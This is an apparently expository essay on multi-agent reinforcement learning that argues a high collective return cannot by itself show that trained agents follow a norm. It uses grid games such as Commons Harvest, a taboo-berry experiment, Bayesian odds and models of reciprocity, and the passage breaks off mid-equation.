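# Inferring norm-following from high collective return in multi-agent learning

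## What would it mean for trained agents to follow a norm?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. Researchers often put such agents into games where selfish play leaves every agent with little reward. Sometimes a trained group still earns a high collective return, and researchers often conclude that it has learned a norm.

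In a hypothetical orchard, five agents get a reward for every apple they eat, and a tree stripped bare never bears again. After long training, no agent picks the last apple on any tree, so the trees keep bearing and the group eats well. It is natural to say that these agents have a norm against taking the last apple, but this is a substantial claim, because the agents are neural networks that cannot explain themselves and researchers have so far measured only how much they ate.

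### Games, policies and returns

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard formal setting, a Markov game with partial observation. At every time step the environment is in some state, which includes where each agent stands and where the apples are. Each agent sees only the part of the state around it and chooses an action, such as stepping forward, turning or firing a beam. All the agents' actions, together with chance, determine the next state. Each agent gets its own reward, which does not increase when a neighbour eats an apple.

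A policy is a function that turns what the agent currently sees into a probability for each possible action. In these experiments the function is a neural network, and learning means adjusting it to increase the agent's expected future reward. An episode is one round of play, which lasts 1,000 steps in the orchard game that Hughes and colleagues use. The environment then resets, and the agents start again with the policies they have learned so far.

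Collective return is the sum of the rewards that all agents obtain in an episode. If $r_i(t)$ is the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, with $N$ agents and $T$ steps, it is

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i(t)$$

Hughes and colleagues also divide by $T$, which doesn't affect how groups rank when all episodes are equally long, but what $r_i$ includes makes a large difference. In their games an agent can fine another with a beam that takes 50 reward from the target and 1 from the user, so every fine lowers the collective return by 51 apples' worth, whatever the state of the orchard. *Altared Environments*, an anonymous preprint about agents that learn under a posted rule, reports a return that includes the penalty for getting zapped but excludes whatever the zapper gained or lost under the rule. The two figures are not comparable, and neither measures norms, since a group can have a high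 return without a norm, or a norm that adds nothing to its return.

Four terms describe how agents are trained and tested. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of one training run, and different seeds give independent runs of the same setup. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself or against the same fixed set of co-learners. Cross-play means testing it with partners from a separate training run. Reward shaping means adding terms to the game's own reward during training. Hughes and colleagues do this when they subtract a penalty from the reward of an agent whose recent rewards differ from those of the others. The orchard agents' return alone does not show whether they come from a single seed, have ever played with partners from another run, or trained on shaped rewards.

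### Three games with a temptation to free-ride

A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many time steps in which what pays each agent individually leaves the group worse off than cooperation would. Hughes and colleagues make this exact by sorting policies into cooperating and defecting ones. Let $c(k)$ be the payoff to a cooperator, and $d(k)$ the payoff to a defector, when $k$ of the other players cooperate. The game is a dilemma if the following hold:

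- Universal cooperation beats universal defection: $c(N-1) > d(0)$.
- Cooperating among cooperators beats cooperating alone: $c(N-1) > c(0)$.
- Defection pays more than cooperation, $d(k) > c(k)$, either when few others cooperate (the "fear" case) or when many do (the "greed" case), or both.

The orchard game is Commons Harvest. In the version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of more than 50 multi-agent games, apples grow in patches, and a patch can stand for a tree. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. An empty spot regrows its apple with a probability per step that depends on how many apples are nearby: 0.025 with three or more, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one, and 0 with none. Picking the last apple therefore kills the tree. Sparing only that apple keeps the tree alive but is a rather poor harvesting rule, because an apple takes 1,000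 steps on average to regrow next to a single apple, against 40 steps next to three.

An agent picking alone would not take the last apple, except near the end of the episode. In a group, as Agapiou and colleagues point out, each agent has an incentive to eat it before another agent does. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), which uses a close variant of the game, calls such apples "endangered apples" and notes that sparing them is rewarded only after a period of regrowth, and only if all players abstain.

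In Clean Up, cooperation takes work instead of restraint. Players eat apples in an orchard, but pollution builds up in a nearby river at a constant rate, and past a threshold no apples grow. Cleaning earns no reward, and the cleaning beam has a short range, so a cleaner has to walk away from the apples. Players who stay in the orchard can eat apples that grow because others cleaned the river. The number of players and the starting conditions vary across studies. Agapiou and colleagues use seven players, while *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) uses groups of five. Hughes and colleagues start each episode with the river already too dirty for apples to grow, so nobody gets any reward until somebody cleans.

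In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants, at first divided equally among red, green and blue. The chance that a berry ripens at a given step is proportional to the number of plants of its colour, so berries would ripen three times as fast if the players turned the whole field one colour. Replanting a berry in another colour earns no reward, so each player would prefer that others do it. The players also prefer different colours. In the default setup, eight get a reward of 2 for a red berry and eight get 2 for a green one, and each gets a reward of 1 for a berry of any other colour. A player that plants takes on the colour it planted and may turn white again after eating, so the others can partly see what it has done recently. The earlier version in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) had 24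 players, five colours and 685 plants, so raw returns from the two versions are not comparable.

All three games usually give agents a beam to fire at one another, and papers call a hit a zap. The effect of a zap depends on the version of the game. In Agapiou and colleagues' Clean Up, a zap removes the target from play for 50 steps. In their Allelopathic Harvest, the first zap freezes and marks the target, and a second within 50 steps removes it for 25 steps and lowers its reward by 10. A sanction is an action that lowers another agent's reward in response to its conduct. Not every zap is a sanction, because players can also use the beam to compete for berries, as Agapiou and colleagues note.

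### Norms as a shared classification

The account of norms closest to these games comes from an economic theory of law. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) modeled how a group without police or courts could deter wrongdoing through collective punishment by its members. The difficulty is getting the members to punish the same things. The International Center for Law & Economics stresses in its summary, *What is Law?*, that they start with different private views of what counts as wrong. If one orchard agent punishes picking the last apple, another punishes picking green apples and a third punishes standing too close, no agent can learn what to avoid.

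Their answer, which *Altared Environments* restates for learning agents, has two parts. The first is a normative classification, which sorts every action into "punishable" or "not punishable" and is common knowledge in the group: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The reasoning behind a label may be complicated, but the label is binary. The second part is enforcement that makes the permitted actions the better choice. Order is stable when most agents comply most of the time. An agent complies when it has an opportunity to take a punishable action and does not take it, so an agent far from every endangered apple in the orchard has neither complied with the norm nor violated it.

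Hadfield and Weingast are mostly interested in enforcement by ordinary members, including those with no personal stake. A third-party sanction is one imposed by an agent that the punished act did not harm. In direct reciprocity, by contrast, an agent treats a partner according to how that partner has treated it. If B strips the tree where A feeds and A zaps B for it, this could be reciprocity. If C, who feeds at the other end of the orchard, walks over and zaps B, the zap needs another explanation. Third-party sanctions are also harder to sustain, because C gives something up and most of the benefit goes to others. C needs a reason to act, and a shared classification gives C's effort a chance of combining with everyone else's.

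This account has the advantage of not requiring language. A classification can come from an institution such as a court or a council of elders, or it can be informal, visible only in what members avoid and punish. *Altared Environments* adds an explicit classification to a version of Allelopathic Harvest. A square in the middle of the map, the "altar", displays the approved berry colour. An agent gains 10 on balance for zapping somebody of another colour and loses 10 for zapping somebody of the approved colour. The agents have to learn that the display is related to these rewards.

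### Three conditions

Let $C_i$ be agent $i$'s own classification, meaning the labels that its behaviour embodies. For this account to fit the orchard agents, the following three conditions must hold.

The agents' classifications have to agree, meaning that for most pairs of agents $i$ and $j$, $C_i$ and $C_j$ should give the same label to most actions that come up in play. Agents can behave alike without agreeing in this way. For example, five agents could all leave the last apple unpicked even though one of them treats picking it as an offence and the other four have no attitude towards it.

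The second condition is that conduct depends on the classification. If picking the last apple were no longer classed as punishable, and the trees grew as before, the agents should begin to pick it more often. A behavioural regularity is a stable pattern in what agents do, whatever its cause, and leaving the last apple is one. To check that their orchard game was a dilemma, Hughes and colleagues produced a very similar pattern by changing the environment so that some agents could not gather apples in areas where they were sparse. Those agents always spared the sparse trees, but they do not meet the second condition, because no change in the classification could have altered what they did.

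Sanctions must also depend on the classification, so the same relabelling should change who gets zapped. An agent that zaps whoever comes near its food fails this condition, even if its victims were about to take a last apple. An agent that would never zap anyone also fails. A group that complies almost perfectly may show no sanctions, so the condition concerns what agents would do if an offence occurred.

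These conditions look circular if the only way to learn an agent's classification is to watch what it avoids and zaps. Researchers can avoid the circularity by finding whatever carries the classification and changing it. With an altar, they can simply change the colour on display. With an informal classification, the carrier is presumably the agents' experience of who got zapped for what, so researchers have to alter that experience instead. Together, the conditions amount to norm-following in the strict sense: acting, and sanctioning others, in a way that depends on the group's normative classification and would change if the classification changed.

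### Two other accounts

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri emphasises the individual's preferences. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2022) summarises her view that whether people follow a social norm depends on what others who matter to them do or approve of. On this view, an orchard agent following a norm would prefer to spare the last apple provided that the others spare it and expect the same of it. An agent that spares the apple whatever the others do would have some other kind of commitment, perhaps closer to a moral rule.

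For agents without language, evidence of this kind would have to come from changing which agents they play with. A researcher could replace two of the five agents with scripted ones that strip every tree, and see whether the other three still hold back. But in Commons Harvest, self-interest would also lead them to stop holding back, because an apple that a neighbour is about to eat is not worth saving. Clean Up gives a better test, because other cleaners make it more tempting to stay in the orchard. An agent that cleans more when others clean is therefore acting against its immediate interest. Even this would be evidence only for the half of the account that concerns what others do. Approval is harder to test, since a zap is nearly the only sign of disapproval these agents can give, and an agent that responds to zaps may just be avoiding the loss of reward.

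In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) requires much less. She objects to defining norms as rules, because it is unclear what a rule is when nobody has written or spoken it, and instead defines normativity by three kinds of behaviour. Agents comply when they tend to do what their group approves of and avoid what it forbids. They enforce when they respond favourably to approved behaviour and unfavourably to forbidden behaviour. They comment when they say what ought to be done. The orchard agents cannot comment, but Heyes holds that commentary is also absent in early childhood, when compliance and enforcement rest on general-purpose processes, including reinforcement learning, that many animals share.

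Heyes counts behaviour as compliant, rather than merely conformist, to the extent that it fits the group's enforcement or commentary. For trained agents, the evidence would be a match between what they avoid and what they zap. The orchard agents would comply if they left the last apple and zapped those who took it, but would only conform if they left it and zapped at random. The enforcer need not understand what it is doing. Heyes thinks much human enforcement is simply a hostile reaction to unfamiliar behaviour, with no judgement that a rule was broken, so an agent that zaps anything unusual could pass her test while failing the third condition above.

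Heyes also gives a reason for caution about third-party sanctions. She reports that people punish strangers fairly often in laboratory games, even when it leaves them worse off, but rarely do so in everyday settings when nobody is watching. This is only a limited problem for Hadfield and Weingast, because they count criticism and exclusion as punishment, and these can take little effort. The grid games offer no such mild options, and a group that seldom zaps might have used them if it could. Still, the three conditions are the right standard for a claim that a group has learned a norm. Unlike Heyes's definition, they separate a norm from a habit that happens to match the group's punishments, and researchers can test them without knowing what an agent expects or prefers.

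### The inference

Agapiou and colleagues especially like the interpretation that training lets agents form "their own artificial civil society, complete with their own conventions, norms, and institutions". They score the trained agents mainly by average return. The inference at issue is from such a score to a claim about norms, and for the orchard it runs as follows.

1. The orchard is a sequential social dilemma, so each agent is tempted to pick the last apple.
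2. After training, the group earns a high collective return.
3. The group could not earn so much unless its members left the last apple alone most of the time.
4. Agents that learn only from their own rewards leave a tempting apple alone because the group classifies picking it as punishable and sanctions those who do.

Conclusion: the group shares a normative classification on which picking the last apple is punishable, and its members follow it.

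## Why can collective return not identify a norm by itself?

In the orchard argument, the group's return is taken to show that its members spared the last apple, and their restraint is taken to show that they share a norm. Each step goes from an effect to only one of its possible causes. Different behavior can produce the same collective return, and the members could spare the last apple without sharing a norm.

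### Different conduct with the same return

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, train agents on a game called Escape Room, which is small enough to work through by hand. At every step each agent chooses to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. Pulling the lever costs an agent 1. In a group of five, the door opens if at least three agents pull the lever in the same step, and every agent at the door then gets 10. Selfish agents end up with about 0, because pulling the lever only ever pays somebody else. In the best possible episode three agents pull and two leave, for a collective return of

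$$10 \times 2 - 1 \times 3 = 17.$$

If four agents pulled and one left, the total would be 6. If only two pulled, the door would stay shut and the total would be −2. A return of 17 therefore shows that three of the five agents pulled the lever, but not which of the ten possible trios did. Suppose that agents A, B and C pull the lever in every episode in one group, while another group rotates through all ten trios. After ten episodes, their rewards are as follows.

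| | A, B and C (each) | D and E (each) | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same three always pull | −10 | 100 | 170 |
| All ten trios take a turn | 34 | 34 | 170 |

Three agents in the first group would have done better by never touching the lever, while every agent in the second has gained. Mohamed and colleagues point out that the collective return is nevertheless 17 per episode in both groups. To distinguish them, they also report each agent's own average over many episodes, which is either −1 or 10 in the first group and 3.4 for every agent in the second, where the agents rotate.

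Individual averages are still weak evidence about norms. The agents in the rotating group may have no norm, because the programmers could have written the rota into the game. The group where A, B and C do all the work looks like plain exploitation, but it might have a norm that assigns lever duty to those three and has the whole group punish any of them who heads for the door.

Agents in Escape Room can punish each other, although they have no beam to fire. If D goes to the door out of turn, the others can stay put, and D gets nothing. As long as nobody goes out of turn, a group that would do this plays identically to a group that would pull the lever anyway, so even a complete recording of their play would not distinguish them. The conditions for norm-following concern what agents would do if somebody broke the rule or if the rule changed, whereas collective return depends only on what they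 actually did.

### How far a high return should shift the odds

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much a high return is worth as evidence. Let $N$ be the hypothesis that the group follows a norm and $H$ the observation that its return is high. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(N \mid H)}{P(\text{not } N \mid H)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(N)}{P(\text{not } N)}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(H \mid N)}{P(H \mid \text{not } N)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

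The prior odds are the odds that a group has a norm before observing its return, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio compares how often groups with a norm earn a high return with how often groups without one do. It can be close to 1 even if norms nearly always produce a high return, because it depends just as much on $P(H \mid \text{not } N)$, the probability of a high return without a norm. That probability is an average over all the other ways the group could have come to behave as it does, weighted by how likely each one is.

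Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher considers four explanations for how a group of agents behaves in an orchard and assumes for simplicity that exactly one is true. The agents may share a norm. They may reciprocate, each sparing the trees of those who spare its own. The layout may keep them apart, so that each agent has its own tree and doesn't have to race others for the last apple. Or the rewards may have been shaped during training. The researcher gives each explanation a starting probability and estimates how often the group would earn a high return if it were true.

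| Explanation (invented numbers) | Probability before | Chance of a high return | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared norm | 20% | 0.9 | 21% |
| Reciprocity | 20% | 0.8 | 19% |
| Layout | 30% | 0.9 | 32% |
| Shaped rewards | 30% | 0.8 | 28% |

Without a norm, the chance of a high return is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.8}{0.8} \approx 0.84,$$

so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.84, or about 1.07. The prior odds of 1 to 4 barely move, and the probability of a norm goes from 20% to 21%.

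A higher return would not necessarily be stronger evidence of a norm. A return within a few apples of the theoretical maximum would be less likely under every explanation, and if it were less likely by the same factor under each, the ratio would stay at 1.07. More successful runs would not help to distinguish a norm from the layout either. If ten independent seeds all gave a high return and the same explanation applied to all ten, the probability of a norm would rise to about 31% and that of the layout to about 46%. Because success is equally likely under both explanations, the layout would remain one and a half times as probable as the norm, as it was at the start, however many successful runs the researcher added.

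An observation is more informative when the explanations predict it with very different probabilities. For example, a researcher might find a way to reclassify picking the last apple as permitted, and the agents might then start picking it. If the chance that they start is 0.7 with a norm and 0.05 without one, the likelihood ratio is 14, and the probability of a norm rises from 21% to about 79%. These figures are also invented, but the update is larger than the one from collective return because the evidence is of a different kind.

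Anyone who infers a norm from return alone must believe that $P(H \mid \text{not } N)$ is small, meaning that groups without norms rarely do well in a dilemma. This is an empirical claim about particular games and training methods. If it were true in some game, a high return there would be good evidence of a norm.

### Norms without a higher return

Conversely, a group can have a rule that its members enforce and obey without earning more for it. Seeing this in practice requires an experiment in which the rules are known in advance and the return can be checked against them. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment, which included an apparently pointless rule.

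The agents walk around a grid eating berries of many colours. Berries regrow so readily that the agents do not compete for them, so the game is not a social dilemma. It is hard because pink berries are poisonous, and the poison takes effect only 100 steps after an agent eats one. From then on, the agent gets 1 point per berry instead of 4. By that time it has eaten many other berries and perhaps met several other agents, so it has great difficulty working out which event caused the loss. Researchers call this a credit assignment problem.

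A taboo could help by bringing the bad consequence closer to the act. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the other agents see it change colour, though it cannot see its own mark. Any of them can then zap it to gain points, which removes the mark. An agent that zaps an unmarked agent loses points. The payoffs in points are as follows.

| Event | Agent that acts | Agent hit | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
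| Eating a berry while healthy | +4 | | +4 |
| Eating a berry while poisoned | +1 | | +1 |
| Zapping a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Zapping an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Even a correct punishment therefore lowers the group's return by 20 points, the value of five berries. If the punishment keeps an agent from poisoning itself, the group makes up the loss once that agent has eaten seven berries at 4 points instead of 1. A misdirected punishment lowers the return by 55 points with no benefit to the group.

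Köster and colleagues compared three conditions, and each population of agents experienced only one of them:

- *No rules.* No berry is taboo, nobody ever gets marked, and zapping never pays.
- *Important rule.* The poisonous berry is taboo.
- *Silly rule.* The poisonous berry is taboo, and so is one harmless berry.

Each population had 12 agents, each with its own neural network, and 8 of them were chosen at random to play in each episode of 1,000 steps. The two conditions with rules had 15 populations each, and the condition without rules had 5. The collective return counts every payoff in the table, including the reward lost through punishment and the reward gained for zapping a marked agent.

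Agents learned to spend less time poisoned only in the two conditions with rules. After the initial period of learning, these groups also earned a higher collective return than the groups without rules, even counting the reward they lost through enforcement. A researcher who saw only these results might conclude that return is a fair guide to whether a group has a working norm.

The comparison between the two sets of rules is less favourable to that conclusion. Agents with the extra taboo learned to avoid the poisonous berry faster, and their time spent poisoned fell to a lower level. Late in training they also ate fewer taboo berries in total than the agents with one taboo, although twice as many kinds were forbidden to them. But the extra taboo raised the group's return only for a while. When Köster and colleagues compared returns in ten equal periods of training, the groups with the extra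 taboo did significantly better in the fourth, fifth and sixth ($p$ = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), and only the fourth and fifth results survive a correction for making ten comparisons. With 15 populations on each side, a small lasting advantage could have gone undetected. Still, comparing only the final returns would have given no reliable sign that one set of groups complied better.

A group that eats less poison earns more from its berries. Banning a harmless berry as well saves nobody from poison, and the group loses 20 points whenever one agent punishes another for eating it. The extra taboo helps indirectly, because agents break it often at first and so get more practice at spotting, chasing and hitting marked agents. These skills work for any taboo, and once enforcement is quick and reliable, agents can more easily learn what to avoid. Köster and colleagues did not test a taboo on the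 harmless berry alone. Such a rule would presumably have left the group worse off than no rule at all, but agents could still have learned to enforce and obey it. Similarly, a group in Allelopathic Harvest could enforce the planting of a colour that none of its members prefers.

Return can also rise quickly when there is no rule to follow. At the start of training, the agents act at random and often zap others that have done nothing wrong, losing 55 points each time. They learn to stop doing this before they learn anything about taboos, which raises collective return. Misdirected zaps disappear fastest in the populations without rules. Much of the early rise in collective return in this game comes from agents learning to avoid these zaps, although the curve looks like a group learning to live together.

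Köster and colleagues tested the agents one at a time to see what they had learned about berries. They copied each agent at 20 points in its training, put the copy in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent, and measured how long it took to eat the berry or zap the agent, up to a limit of 30 steps. The copies did not learn during the test. Agents from both conditions with rules came to avoid the poisonous berry, and agents with the extra taboo also avoided the harmless forbidden berry. They were not just reacting to a neighbour about to fire, because the berry was the only other thing in the room. Avoiding the harmless berry is especially clear evidence of the taboo's influence, because the only bad consequence of eating it during training was punishment.

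Some evidence suggests that enforcement came first and caused the compliance. Among the 15 populations with the important rule alone, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth ($r = -0.79$). With the extra taboo, the correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance ($r = -0.39$, $p = 0.15$), though these populations all punished a lot early on and spent little time poisoned later, which leaves less variation to correlate. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations could be confounded, because all the agents in a population react to one another. The individual tests gave a similar pattern.

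These agents did not develop a norm of their own. The experimenters decided which berries were taboo, had the game mark offenders, and rewarded agents generously for hitting them. Köster and colleagues acknowledge this, and they do not claim to have shown that punishment would arise without that reward. They also did not change the taboo for agents that had already learned it, so the experiment does not show how far trained agents would adapt if different berries became taboo. This limits what the experiment can show about the origin of norms. It matters less for judging return as evidence, because the rules were built in and we therefore know which groups had one taboo, two or none. The final returns reliably separated groups with taboos from groups without, but not groups with one taboo from groups with two.

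### What a high return does establish

Collective return is easy to measure, and it is better evidence of norm-following in a real dilemma than in the berry game. If every agent in a dilemma is selfish, the group's return is low, so a high return means that not every agent played selfishly in the way the game tempts them to. In Escape Room, a return of 17 proves that three agents each took a penalty to pull a lever that gave them nothing in that episode. In the version of Clean Up that starts with a dirty river, any apple proves that an agent cleaned.

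This last property makes return a useful check on measures of compliance. An agent that never moves eats no poisonous berries, spends no time poisoned, breaks no taboo and zaps nobody by mistake, so it appears fully compliant by those measures. It also earns nothing from berries, which a researcher who looks at its return will notice. In the orchard, five agents standing still would spare every apple. Counting compliance only when an agent had an opportunity to break the rule removes some of these cases, but an agent that stands next to an apple and is bad at harvesting still appears to comply. The single-object tests in the berry experiment needed a similar safeguard, since an agent too slow to reach anything within 30 steps would have seemed to avoid every berry. Köster and colleagues therefore also tested the agents with four ordinary berries that were neither poisonous nor taboo.

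The defence works only if researchers also train a baseline of selfish agents in the same version of the game, with the same number of players and the same payoffs, and show that they do much worse. Even then, a group of selfish agents can beat the baseline, because it measures only one way of training such agents. In Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues trained a control that merely rescaled each agent's own reward, and it averaged 302 points, compared with 211 for ordinary selfish learners.

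A high return also does not show how the group divided the work. In a blog post about the berry experiment, Köster and colleagues describe an earlier study in which agents learned to take turns cleaning a river. The game allowed other solutions, such as a division into territories, so the researchers had to look at who cleaned and when to find out which one the agents had reached.

The invented orchard example can show how much of the defence remains. Suppose the researcher is not sure that the agents learned to cooperate, and gives selfish play a probability of 50% before seeing the return. The four other explanations share the remaining half in the same proportions as before, so the norm starts at 10%. If selfish agents have only a 2% chance of a high return, observing one cuts the probability of selfish play from 50% to about 2% and raises the probability of a norm to about 21%. The return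 is useful evidence here, but only because it nearly rules out selfish play. Even if selfish agents could never earn a high return, the norm would still end up at about 21%, because ruling out selfish play also raises the probabilities of reciprocity, the layout and shaped rewards in almost the same proportion.

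## Could reciprocity between individuals explain the cooperation?

Suppose two orchard agents, A and B, feed at neighbouring trees. A leaves the last apple on B's tree because B has always left the last apple on A's, and B spares A's tree for the same reason. Each agent needs only some memory of how its partner has treated it. It doesn't need a view about what counts as an offence, or to care what happens at other trees.

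### Why two selfish players can cooperate

The standard model of reciprocity between individuals is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets $R = 3$ if both cooperate and $P = 1$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T = 5$ and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two selfish players who meet only once both defect.

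Repetition can change this if the players care enough about later rounds. Let a reward lose value with each round of delay, so that a reward one round away is worth $\delta$ times as much as the same reward now. This number, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose both players use a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. A player that always cooperates gets

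$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}.$$

A player that defects now gets $T$ once and $P$ in every later round, which is worth $T + \delta P/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

At $\delta = 0.9$, for example, cooperating yields 30 and defecting yields 14, while at $\delta = 0.4$ cooperating yields 5 and defecting about 5.7. The threat is credible because once both players are defecting, a player that cooperated alone would get 0 instead of 1.

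Tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, is more forgiving but requires more patience here. A player that defects once and then resumes cooperating gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so $\delta$ has to be at least 2/3.

Two patient grim-trigger players have a collective return of 6 per round, as do two unconditional cooperators and two players who share a norm against defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) point out in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that grim-trigger players earn the same as cooperators, although they would defect in situations that never arise. As in Escape Room, the record of play is also the same for all three pairs.

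Reciprocity is harder to direct at a single agent in a larger group. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) covers only two-player games because it is clear in them who defected and whom the punishment will affect. If an agent in a five-player game of Clean Up stops cleaning to punish a free-rider, it also hurts the other three. In the orchard, however, an agent can strip only the offender's tree, and in most of the grid games it can zap the offender. Reciprocity is therefore a more plausible explanation in games where an agent can tell who harmed it and retaliate against that agent alone.

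### How learning agents come to reciprocate

Learning agents may not find cooperation even when patient players could sustain it. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96, where the threshold is also 1/2. Ordinary learners still averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the −2 they would get if both always defected. Early work on deep-learning agents therefore either built in reciprocity or changed how the agents learned.

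Lerer and Peysakhovich built it in. Their agent, a version of tit-for-tat for games with many steps, works as follows.

1. Before play, the researchers train one pair of policies on the sum of both players' rewards and another pair on each player's own reward. The first pair learns to cooperate and the second to defect.
2. During play, the agent compares its partner's action with what the cooperative policy would have done. It simulates how the game would continue after each action and estimates how much the partner gained by deviating.
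3. It adds up these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

They tested this agent in Coins, a game for two players on a 5 × 5 board. A player gets a reward of 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The table gives average rewards per game.

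| Strategy | Reward against a copy of itself | Reward against a defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Learned tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Two reciprocators earned nearly as much as two unconditional cooperators. Grim trigger, which works well in theory, did no better than constant defection, because the agent treated every departure from its preferred cooperative move as a defection, including harmless ones. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new, selfish agent against each kind of fixed partner. It learned to exploit the unconditional cooperator and to cooperate with the reciprocator. An agent that appears to follow a norm may therefore be selfish and have a partner whose response to cheating would lower its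 return.

Foerster and colleagues changed the learning rule instead. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the adjustable numbers in the two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to increase $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, as if the other agent were fixed. Their learner tries to increase

$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

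where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the step that agent 2 is about to take to improve its own return, and $\eta$ is the assumed size of that step. Agent 1 can influence this step, since it depends on $\theta_1$. If agent 1 answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, agent 2 earns more by cooperating and learns to do so.

Over 50 training runs, pairs of these learners averaged a return of −1.06 per round, close to the −1 that constant cooperation earns. They played in line with tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners. In Coins, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour, while ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour. That share fell to about 60% when the agents had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour.

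The method's results depend on the size of the learning step it assumes the opponent takes. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports that learners using the method always ended up defecting when the assumed step was much smaller than the real one, and almost always cooperated when it was about three times too large. *COLA* (2022) criticises the rule as inconsistent because each agent assumes the other is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use the rule.

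*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) extended reciprocity to groups of five, with one selfish learner, the "innovator", and four "imitators" playing Clean Up and a version of the orchard game. An imitator gets an extra reward for being as nice as the innovator. One version of the imitator uses a hand-written measure of niceness, for instance the amount of waste an agent has recently removed. In the other, a network learns to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's own future reward. The imitators respond within an episode, so if the innovator stops cleaning, they soon stop too.

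In both games the groups earned more than groups of selfish agents. In Clean Up, the innovator periodically went to the river and several imitators followed. When Eccles and colleagues replaced the imitators with copies of the trained innovator and continued training, cleaning and collective return quickly fell. They also measured how much each agent influenced the others, using a separate network trained to predict the agents' actions. With the hand-made measure of niceness, the innovator's influence on the imitators was 0.97, against 0.27 between selfish agents. With the learned measure it was 0.35, so the evidence for reciprocity is weaker in that case.

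Eccles and colleagues say that the learned measure encodes a social norm because it is a standard the imitators share. But the imitators share a way of reciprocating, not a normative classification, because the measure does not separate permitted conduct from punishable conduct. If the innovator never cleans, the imitators match it perfectly by never cleaning either, and by this measure nobody has done anything wrong.

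More recent agents can learn to cooperate with fewer special mechanisms. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, train agents with memory on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. An agent plays half its episodes against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. It isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it learns to infer this from the partner's moves and adapt within the episode. Because it adapts, a partner can extort it by pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two learners try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

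Each agent in this work learns only from its own reward, and one of the two training methods was standard, so a researcher can no longer dismiss reciprocity just because the agents were ordinary selfish learners. But the learners needed a variety of partners to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues trained them only against each other, they ended up defecting.

### Strangers who punish the next person they meet

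Reciprocity can work even among players who never know whom they are facing. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, and Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, studied communities in which players are paired at random each round, cannot recognise each other, and see only what happens in their own matches. In Kandori's contagion strategy, as Pei (2023) describes it in *Lecture 16*, a player cooperates until either player defects in one of its matches, and from then on it defects against everyone.

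A community of four, with the payoffs from before, shows how this deters. Suppose A defects against B in the first round. In the second round, A meets B again with probability 1/3, gets 1, and the other two notice nothing. With probability 2/3, A meets a player that still cooperates and gets 5, while B defects against the fourth player, and from then on all four defect. If $W$ is what A can expect from the second round on, then

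$$W = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 + \delta W) + \tfrac{2}{3}\left(5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right).$$

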